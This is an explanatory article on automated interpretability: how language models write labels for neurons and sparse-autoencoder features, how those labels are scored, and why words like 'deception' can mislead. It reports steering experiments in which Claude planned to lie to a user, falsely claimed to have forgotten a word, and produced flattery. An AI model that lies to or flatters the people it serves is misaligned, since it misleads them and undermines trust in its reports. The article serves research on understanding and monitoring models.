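# Psychological words in the labels that language models write for neurons and features

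## How one language model names the parts of another

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another respond to. A language model such as GPT-2 or Claude is a neural network that predicts text, and its internal parts have no built-in names. There are far too many parts for people to inspect one at a time, so researchers collect texts that a part responds to, show those texts to a second model and ask for a short description. Some descriptions are plain, such as "instances of the word 'gig'". Others use words that people ordinarily apply to minds, such as fear, deception or inner conflict, and it is much less clear what people can learn about the model from these.

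### Neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, partly based on earlier tokens, and the model uses the final list to give every possible next token a probability. Each layer contains a block of simple units called neurons. A neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds at a given token. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive.

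A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more patterns than it has neurons. Each pattern has its own combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. This works because most patterns are absent from most texts, so they seldom interfere with one another.

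Superposition only partly explains why neurons have mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with the mixed meaning. Bricken and colleagues concluded that designing models to have neurons with one meaning each would not work, which may have been too pessimistic. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model that keeps only its strongest neuron activations reached 0.866 on an automated interpretability test where chance is 0.5, while an ordinary model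 with the same predictive loss reached 0.605.

For a model that already exists, the usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the vector of activations at one token, b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large totals of fᵢ(x), and the second penalty drives most of the fᵢ(x) to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active at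 a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore lie outside anything the features, or their names, could describe.

### From texts to a label

The naming procedure comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Most later work builds on this procedure, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025). It uses three models. The explainer writes a description, or label, for a neuron or feature in the subject model, which is the model being studied. The scorer then uses the label to predict where that neuron or feature is active.

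Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for features. They ran the subject model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed underneath. For one feature, the snippets included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer produced a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. They then gave the scorer the label and a mixture of texts, and it predicted which texts activated the feature. Scoring methods differ in what the scorer predicts (a strength for every token, a yes or no for a whole text, or whether someone has marked the right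 tokens), but in all of them a label scores well if it helps predict activity.

The explainer in this procedure receives snippets, numbers and a prompt. It has no access to the inside of the subject model or to what that model goes on to write. The prompt used by Paulo and colleagues includes a worked example in which the snippets mark idioms such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer describes them as common idioms in text with positive sentiment. The marked tokens support "idioms", but the sentiment comes from the surrounding sentences, one of which is about somebody who thought Scotland was boring. Explainers could learn from such an example to add emotional glosses of their own, though the example is not evidence that they do.

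The choice of snippets matters too. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability*, a summary for a university class, that OpenAI gave its explainer the 20 most strongly activating texts out of 50,000. Such texts make a pattern easy to see but can hide what the feature does the rest of the time.

### Four kinds of label

Feldhus and Kopf place the patterns that labels describe on a spectrum. Lexical patterns, such as words that start with "anti-", are at one end, followed by grammatical roles and then broad categories of meaning, such as legal terminology. Psychological labels, which use a word for a mental state, motive or mental act, would fall among the categories of meaning.

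Real examples of each are easy to find on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels and data for features. Many of its features for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, come from Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, which supplied about 25,000 features for each of twelve layers. One of these has the purely lexical label "gig". The site also lists the tokens that a feature most directly makes more likely to come next. The "gig" feature responds to "gig", and its top three tokens are "abytes", "abyte" and "apixel", which complete words such as "gigabytes".

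Neuronpedia records that GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled one syntactic feature "words ending with the suffix 'ed'" and GPT-4o mini later labeled it "past tense verbs". Both labels fit "walked", but only the later one fits "went", and only the earlier one fits "naked", which is not a verb. A topical label, such as "references to specific baseball teams, particularly the Red Sox and Astros", is less problematic. Neuronpedia lists "Sox" as the token that this feature promotes most.

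The psychological example is a feature that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled "words related to fear or anxiety" and GPT-4o mini labelled "expressions of fear and anxiety". According to Neuronpedia, it is located at the input to the model's first layer. No layer has mixed in information from neighbouring tokens by then, so the feature's activation can depend only on the token itself and its position. It cannot distinguish "I am afraid" from "don't be afraid". "Words related to fear" is therefore a fair description, while "expressions of fear" suggests that somebody is expressing fear, which the feature cannot detect. The labels differ by only a word or two and would probably help a scorer about equally.

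### Three readings of "deception"

Templeton and colleagues compare automated labels to a helpful "variable name". Renaming a variable doesn't change how a program runs, and relabeling a feature doesn't change what the feature does, but a reader who reasons from the label can be misled. Another GPT-2 small feature, from layer 8, has the label "words indicating deception or distortion of information" from GPT-3.5 Turbo on Neuronpedia, and GPT-4o mini also used the word "deception". A reader could interpret that word in at least three ways.

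On the topic reading, the text is about deception. The procedure was built to support this reading, and the evidence for it is a broad sample of texts in which the feature is active where deception comes up and inactive elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues checked half of this for four features chosen for their simple interpretations, by having Claude 3 Opus grade roughly a thousand activations of each against its description. They found it hard to measure the other half, whether a feature responds reliably whenever its supposed concept appears. A plainer label can also pass such a check. The tokens that the GPT-2 feature promotes include "perceptions", "inaccurate", "misrepresent" and "assumptions", and a person can be inaccurate without deceiving anyone. To choose between "deception" and "claims that may be wrong", a researcher would need texts that fit only one of the two labels, such as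 reports of honest mistakes.

On the effect reading, the feature makes the model more likely to write something deceptive, or at least something about deception. Those are different effects, and the tokens that the GPT-2 feature promotes suggest the second. Researchers test for such effects by steering, which means raising or lowering the feature's activation while the model runs and seeing what changes in its output. A label based on activating texts does not establish what the feature does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that a capital letter comes next or might count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made its model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the neuron labels that GPT-4 wrote as causal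 claims in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and found little or no causal force even in the highest-confidence labels.

Sometimes a feature does have the effect its label suggests. When Templeton and colleagues held a "secrecy or discreetness" feature at five times its maximum activation, Claude's reasoning scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user. This is good evidence that the feature can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence about what it does at its normal strength. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about a hatred feature raised to twenty times its maximum, noting that the output does not show what the model would write when operating normally.

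On the state reading, the model itself is deceiving someone or is set to. Evidence for this has to come partly from outside the feature. A researcher would need cases in which the model asserts something it demonstrably has the information to reject. The feature would have to be active in those cases but inactive when the model makes an innocent error or writes a story about a swindler. A feature can be active, accurately named and causally important without meeting that standard. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet had to complete a sentence about how John feels after John has said that he wants to be alone. One of the two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" was accurately named "sadness", but the name referred to John's feelings.

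In a harder case from the same work, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have done so, though it cannot. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that reply, and when they raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The experiment supports an effect reading. A state reading, in which Claude was torn, remains possible but would take further tests, because a feature that steers the output towards a speaker who describes a dilemma might produce the same confession. The texts that activate this feature most are about people facing dilemmas ("Wow, I am so torn").

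Anthropic's researchers warned in the same paper against reading much into the mere existence of features for lying or power-seeking, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and "actually lying in the real world" differ. They added a second warning about features for emotion and consciousness, some of which became active when people asked Claude about itself. They suggested that a model might use its emotion features when telling someone that it has no emotions.

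### Concepts and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes finding out which concepts are active in a system from finding out its propositional attitudes. These are stances, such as belief, desire or supposition, that a system takes towards a proposition. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal. Even an accurate list of active features leaves out how the concepts combine and what attitude the system takes towards the resulting proposition.

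One could object that this standard is too demanding, since it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs at all. Chalmers responds by allowing a weaker notion of attitudes, on which even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. So a state reading of "deception" need not imply consciousness, or even a mind. It still requires an attitude, and Chalmers thinks published work does not clearly show that sparse autoencoders pick out attitudes, though he does not rule out that some features correspond to them.

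Even a careful writer can easily confuse these readings. Chalmers describes Claude's sycophancy feature as active when the model is being sycophantic. The examples Templeton and colleagues print for their sycophantic praise feature are lines of flattery addressed to other people, including the Emperor Nero. In their experiment, they artificially increased the feature's activation, and the model produced flattery. These results concern the feature's topic and effect, and don't establish whether it is active when Claude flatters a user unprompted.

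It is unclear whether explainers prefer psychological words when a plainer one would fit. A direct test would need a set of features for which both kinds of label are available and a count of how often explainers choose the psychological one, and no such count seems to have been published. The scores might not reveal such a preference either. GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer in OpenAI's study, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct filled both roles in much of the work by Paulo and colleagues, so the scorer shares any habit of association the explainer has. Paulo and colleagues also point out that randomly chosen inactive texts seldom contain the word on which a feature is active. A scorer given such texts could do well with the label "deception" even if the feature responded only to the word "misleading".

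## GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and the simulation test

In a study published in May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. Its scoring method, which researchers have since largely replaced, penalizes overly broad labels too lightly. This matters for psychological labels, because "deception" covers far more text than "the word false".

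### Writing a description

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI recorded activations on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations. OpenAI may have picked these five from the 20 texts that Atkinson and Feucht mention. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol based on OpenAI's that takes the 20 top fragments, gives five to GPT-4 and uses another five for scoring.

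The prompt listed the excerpts one token per line, each followed by a tab and its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. It also contained worked examples. In one, an announcement of a science prize, the neuron responded almost only to the word "seminal", and the sample answer was "language related to something being groundbreaking". The answer "the word 'seminal'" would have fitted that passage just as well. Another sample answer was only about the word "variant" and others with the same root, so the examples did not all push GPT-4 towards broad descriptions.

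GPT-4 used this material to write short descriptions such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. Lee and colleagues later tried simpler prompts, which improved the scores of GPT-3.5's descriptions but made no significant difference to those of GPT-4's.

Top excerpts can fit both a narrow label and a broad one. For example, if a neuron responds to the word "false" and its five strongest excerpts happen to come from reports of fraud trials, both "the word false" and "deception" fit all five. The prompt doesn't show that the neuron doesn't activate on "he lied to the jury", so GPT-4 has no evidence for choosing between the two labels, and only the scoring step could reveal a bad choice.

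### The simulation score

OpenAI also used GPT-4 as its scorer, which it calls the simulator. The simulator reads the description and a new excerpt and predicts the neuron's activation for each token. The method uses both the simulator's best guess and the probabilities it assigns to the possible values. Lee and colleagues could not obtain those probabilities from GPT-4, so they used a GPT-3.5 model as their simulator.

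The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real and the predicted activations. Let aₜ be the real activation at token t and sₜ the simulated one, and let ā and s̄ be their averages over all tokens in all the scoring excerpts. Then

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change the score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) applied this formula to OpenAI's stored predictions for 400 neurons and reproduced every neuron's published score.

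Here is an invented example, in which a neuron responds only to the word "false":

| | He | told | a | false | story | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "the word false" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Predicted from "deception" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.79 |

For "deception", the averages are 1.6 and 4, the products in the numerator sum to 48, and the two sums of squares are 51.2 and 72. The score is therefore 48/√(51.2 × 72), or about 0.79. The simulator wrongly predicted activity on "told" and "story", but the broader label loses only about a fifth of the score because the highest prediction is still on the right token. If the sentence were part of a 64-token excerpt with zeros everywhere else, the score would be 0.81.

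Suppose the scoring texts also include "She lied to her sister", on which the neuron is silent. A simulator given "the word false" predicts zeros for the whole sentence and keeps its perfect score. If a simulator given "deception" predicts 10 on "lied" and zeros on the sentence's other words, its score over the two sentences drops to 0.58. The formula can therefore penalise a broad label if some of the scoring texts fit that label but not the narrow one.

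### Top-activating and random excerpts

Scoring a description on random excerpts is difficult because most neurons are active so rarely that a few excerpts may contain no strong activation. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combined five of the neuron's top-activating excerpts with five random ones. Scores on random excerpts alone were low and fell with depth in the network, while top-and-random scores were more encouraging. Atkinson and Feucht mention another difficulty, that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description.

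Neither the top excerpts nor the random ones are good at exposing a label that is too broad. The top excerpts were chosen because the neuron is active in them, so a broad label will usually fit. The random ones help only if they happen to contain a counterexample. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues calculate the chance of catching such an error for a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what that description covers is wrong. If a fraction p of excerpts in the corpus mention 2001, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the error has about a 0.5% chance of showing up, and otherwise the description could get a perfect score.

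The list of contributions to OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 neurons credits Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were overly broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" achieved a high score. Such an explanation has good recall, meaning that it covers most of the cases in which the neuron is active, but poor precision, because the neuron is inactive in many of the cases it covers.

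The fault seems to lie more in the choice of excerpts than in the correlation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring labels by randomly removing correct instances from a label or adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Ordinary Pearson correlation was one of five that passed both tests, while top-and-random sampling failed at least one. They illustrate the problem with a unit in an image model that responds to pets. On three pictures of dogs and cats and three of other animals, the label "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. "Deception" would be too broad in the same way for a neuron that responds to "false".

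### What the scores showed

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the released data, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". The invented "deception" label would score almost exactly 0.8, although its neuron's only connection to deception is one word.

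The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147, and Chen's sample of 400 neurons averaged 0.160, less than the 0.227 that Chen obtained with a rule that ignored the descriptions. A low score could mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern or that there was none to find, and both probably happened. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, so GPT-4 was missing something. But scores also fell sharply for larger subject models, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

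OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues reported that the thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. The research group EleutherAI later found that many features in GPT-2's early layers respond to particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text. If the same is true of neurons, high scores were easiest to get where a lexical label was likely to be right, and they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could identify more abstract patterns.

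OpenAI also tried to find directions that were easier to describe than single neurons. Gao's procedure started from a random combination of neurons, had GPT-4 describe it, and then adjusted the combination so that its activity better matched what the simulator predicted from the description. After several rounds in layer 10, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the procedure changed these directions to fit their descriptions, whereas a neuron is fixed before anyone describes it. If GPT-4's first description had been "deception", the procedure would have looked for the combination that best matched GPT-4's predictions of where deception occurs. The result might be a useful detector, but its high score would not show that GPT-2 itself used such a category.

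### Token tables, counterexamples and ablation

OpenAI developed three further checks, and each could in principle help to choose between a psychological label and a plainer one.

The simplest baseline was a lookup table, which used no description. It stored the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary and predicted that average wherever the token appeared. In another version, GPT-4 described the tokens with the highest averages without seeing them in context. Dan Mossing found many of the less trivial neurons, including some that responded to similes, by comparing GPT-4's descriptions with such baselines.

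A lookup table represents the lexical hypothesis, that the neuron responds to certain tokens regardless of context. For the invented neuron, a table with 8 for "false" and 0 for every other token would score 1.0. If "deception" predicts a neuron's activity no better than the table does, the score is no reason to prefer the psychological word. If it predicts better, context must matter in some way, but the pattern might still be grammatical, as with "stop" after "don't".

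For the revision step, OpenAI prompted GPT-4 to list possible counterexamples to its own description, ran these through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 revise the description based on the activations. This raised the scores. It also supplies evidence that the top excerpts lack. Given the draft label "deception", GPT-4 might propose sentences about lies, forgeries and disguises that avoid the word "false". If the neuron activated on none of them, that would be a strong reason to narrow the label. The step works only if the explainer proposes the right alternatives, and it could easily test "deception" on more kinds of deception without ever trying "false teeth". Later researchers often skipped this step. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), existing methods mostly write a description once or pick the best of several. *NeuronScope* brings back repeated revision and attributes "vague generalizations" to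 the single-description format.

The most demanding check was ablation scoring, which measures whether errors in the simulated activations matter to GPT-2's output. The researchers overwrite the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compare the model's next-token probabilities with its normal ones. They then repeat this with the neuron held at its average value:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

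Each D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the model's normal output. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. A score of 1 means that the output stays the same when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and a score of 0 means that the simulated activations preserve the output no better than a constant would. The procedure took a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. It also confirmed that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case some predicted activations well for reasons that nobody could understand.

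Even a perfect ablation score would not support reading a label as a description of the neuron's effect on the output. If a simulator given the description "the word false" predicted every activation correctly, it would score 1, though the description contains no information about which words the neuron makes more likely. Ablation scoring gives more weight to activations that affect the output, but it still tests a description of the input.

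### Testing the best descriptions on new sentences

OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe only a correlation. A few months later, Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. They checked separately for false positives and misses.

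To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted a description and write a sentence around each, then recorded whether the neuron was active. For the description "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5 listed words as different as "grateful", "crucial" and "ignore". To find misses, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether each fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

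Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not activate on about a third of the words that fit their descriptions. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the sequences that activated the neurons did not fit their descriptions. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, against 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with neurons at random. GPT-4's descriptions contained real information, but much less than a simulation score of 0.8 suggests. Within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), although only a strong relationship would show up in a range as narrow as 0.8 to 1. The recall test may also have been somewhat too strict, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only that its best descriptions covered the strongest activity.

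Descriptions based on form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. This fits the suspicion that labels about the form of words are more reliable than labels about their meaning. It is weak evidence about psychological labels, because the other descriptions cover topics as varied as days of the week and technology, and the study gives no separate figure for words about minds.

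GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "days of the week", but the neuron also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the preposition "on", and it tended not to respond to days that did not follow "on". GPT-4 had named the topic of the strongest examples and missed the grammatical pattern. Another neuron, described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite. They found at least six such cases among 100 descriptions that they inspected by hand. With a psychological label, the same error might mean that a neuron labelled "honesty" responds just as strongly to dishonesty, which would mislead anyone who used it to monitor a model. Most of the remaining errors involved unrelated but coherent patterns, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

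Vague wording made the descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues asked whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Similarly, "words related to deception" could cover only words like "lie" and "fraud", or also "mask", "poker" and "spy", and a broad interpretation makes the description harder to refute. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be better for writing explanations.

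The researchers tested for causal effects by swapping neuron activations between prompts. Suppose a model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the same prompt again, but set a neuron to the activation it has during "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year in a form that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. They ran such tests on groups of neurons whose descriptions, about 80,000 in total, mentioned numbers, verbs, locations or a few other common concepts. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities, with 256 pairs of prompts for each.

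On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones, though descriptions that mentioned numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant tokens had much larger effects, and in the first layer the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the total effect. GPT-4's descriptions were therefore a poor guide to the neurons that mattered. Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour in the expected way on any task, which suggests that one neuron is usually too small a unit to represent a concept alone. None of the tasks involved a psychological concept, but there is no obvious reason why GPT-4 would be better at finding neurons for deception than for verbs.

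### What replaced the method

Researchers have largely moved from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features, but the basic procedure is now standard for both, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). Neuronpedia still uses OpenAI's prompt, under the name *oai_token-act-pair*, to explain features with newer models such as GPT-4o. Its May 2025 version, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, includes an instruction to leave out phrases like "phrases related to".

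The simulation score has fared less well, partly because it is expensive. EleutherAI calculated in July 2024 that scoring a million features by simulation would cost about $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with $2,540 for methods in which the scorer makes only yes-or-no judgements. Paulo and colleagues later introduced five cheaper scores. EleutherAI's two main replacements, detection and fuzzing, correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. The new scores were still lenient towards broad labels, as EleutherAI acknowledged that they also favoured recall.

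## Labels for sparse-autoencoder features and the detection and fuzzing tests

EleutherAI's replacement for simulation scores a label by how well a reader can use it to separate texts that activate a feature from texts that do not. EleutherAI published the first version of its pipeline in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues extended it and released the code as a library called delphi. A post on the forum LessWrong, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, calls delphi the current standard for labelling features. The post also reports a manual check of delphi's labels for 50 features of Google's Gemma 2, which found fault with 38% of them. Some labels were too broad or too narrow, some described the input when the feature was about the output, and some were simply wrong.

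### The texts behind a label

OpenAI showed its explainer only the texts with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with drawing texts at random from everything that activates the feature, and with drawing them evenly from each tenth, or decile, of the range of activation strengths.

The choice of texts can change the kind of label the explainer writes. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the explainer used the top texts to write a label about a concept, a buffer that separates or protects one thing from another. When the texts came from the whole range, the label also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. These words share letters with "buffer" but not its meaning, so the feature was responding partly to spelling. The second label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first. Weaker examples such as "fake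 leather" could count against a psychological label in the same way.

A wider sample can also hide a real pattern. For another feature, the label written from the top texts was about food and leftovers, and it scored 0.89 on both tests. The label written from texts across the whole range was a vague one about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. Over more than 500 features, the median fuzzing score was 0.77 with sampling by decile, 0.76 with random sampling and 0.73 with top texts. Labels from top texts were better for ruling out inactive texts but missed more of the weak activations.

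Other choices made less difference. Showing the explainer 10 texts instead of 40 lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.73. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human scored about the same. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help. In the first version of the pipeline, EleutherAI found that it made the explainer focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

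Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features. Testing the labels costs far more. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per feature, they estimated $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing, each about thirty times the cost of labeling the same number of features.

### Detection and fuzzing

Detection measures whether a label picks out the right texts. In the 2024 version, EleutherAI took five texts from each decile of activation strength, 50 in all, and added 20 random texts on which the feature was inactive. The scorer received the label and five shuffled texts at a time, with no marks or activations, and answered 1 or 0 for each text. The prompt describes the label as "a certain feature of text", so detection tests the topic reading of the label.

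With 50 activating texts and 20 inactive ones, a scorer that always answered 1 would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight:

hit rate = activating texts accepted / all activating texts

correct-rejection rate = inactive texts rejected / all inactive texts

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + correct-rejection rate) / 2

A scorer that always answers 1 has a hit rate of 1 and a correct-rejection rate of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing. A scorer that accepts 45 of the 50 activating texts and rejects 16 of the 20 inactive ones gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2, or 0.85. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 texts of each kind, so balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy in their tests.

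Fuzzing tests whether a label fits the tokens that activate a feature. EleutherAI took seven activating texts from each decile, marked the activating tokens in five of them, and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The scorer was supposed to accept a text only if every marked token fitted the label. It did very badly on the wrongly marked texts, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. Chen later found that the position of the marks in stored fuzzing tests can reveal the correct answer.

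The two tests catch different mistakes. If a feature responded to commas in texts about fraud, the label "intent to deceive" would score well on detection, because the texts fit, and badly on fuzzing, because commas have nothing to do with deceit. Paulo and colleagues report the opposite case. A feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could identify a marked "is" as a verb of this kind, but such verbs are so common that the label didn't help it find the texts where the feature was active.

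*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes a smaller version of the detection test. GPT-4o mini writes labels for 1,000 features and then judges 14 texts for each: 10 random ones, the two with the strongest activations, and two drawn with probability proportional to their activation. The score is accuracy. A judge that rejected every text would score 0.71 if none of the 10 random texts activated the feature, so 0.8 on this test is a much weaker result than a balanced accuracy of 0.8. Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also found considerable noise in the suite's scores. Other tests commonly use random inactive texts too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which traces most of the variance in label scores to choices in the pipeline, uses 10 per feature.

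### Agreement with other scores and with people

Paulo and colleagues also tried two other scoring methods that don't prompt a model for a judgment. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the texts into vectors, then ranks the texts by their similarity to the label. It is the cheapest method, at about $50 per 100,000 features. Surprisal scoring measures how much easier it is for a language model to predict a text after the label than after the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". The researchers checked how similarly the methods ranked 800 labels, using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels.

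| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. Its agreement with human ratings is reassuring, but those ratings are a weak check on whether a label is too broad. Raters saw a label with one text at a time and rated it on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". Someone who saw "fake" marked in a report of fraud could reasonably give "intent to deceive" the top rating, but could not tell from that text how many other descriptions of deceit the feature does not activate on.

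Testing features without labels avoids the problem of wording. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people and language models four texts that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked them to find the intruder. People were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with people's. A high score means the feature has a pattern people can recognise, but it doesn't support any particular description of that pattern. A person might find the intruder because the other four texts all contain the word "fake", or because they are all about fraud.

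### Scoring what a feature does

Some features are hard to describe from the texts that activate them. EleutherAI found one in a small model, Pythia, that was active on various function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could not describe the feature until it was given the tokens that the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself". The right description is that the feature promotes gendered pronouns, but this would hardly help a detection scorer, which would have to predict where Pythia was likely to write such a pronoun.

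Intervention scoring is Paulo and colleagues' test for labels of this kind. They take 40 prompts that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first activating token. For ten of the prompts, they raise the feature's activation and show the explainer which next tokens became more likely. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a short label such as "numbers". For the other 30 prompts, the subject model writes up to eight tokens with the feature raised and up to eight without. The scorer reads each passage, followed by a statement that it contains an amplified amount of something, and calculates how probable the label is as the next words. The score is the average difference:

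S = E[log p(label | text with the feature raised)] − E[log p(label | ordinary text)]

A positive score means the label is easier to guess from the altered text. A strong enough push would make a model repeat the same few words, which would be easy to describe. The researchers therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the push shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

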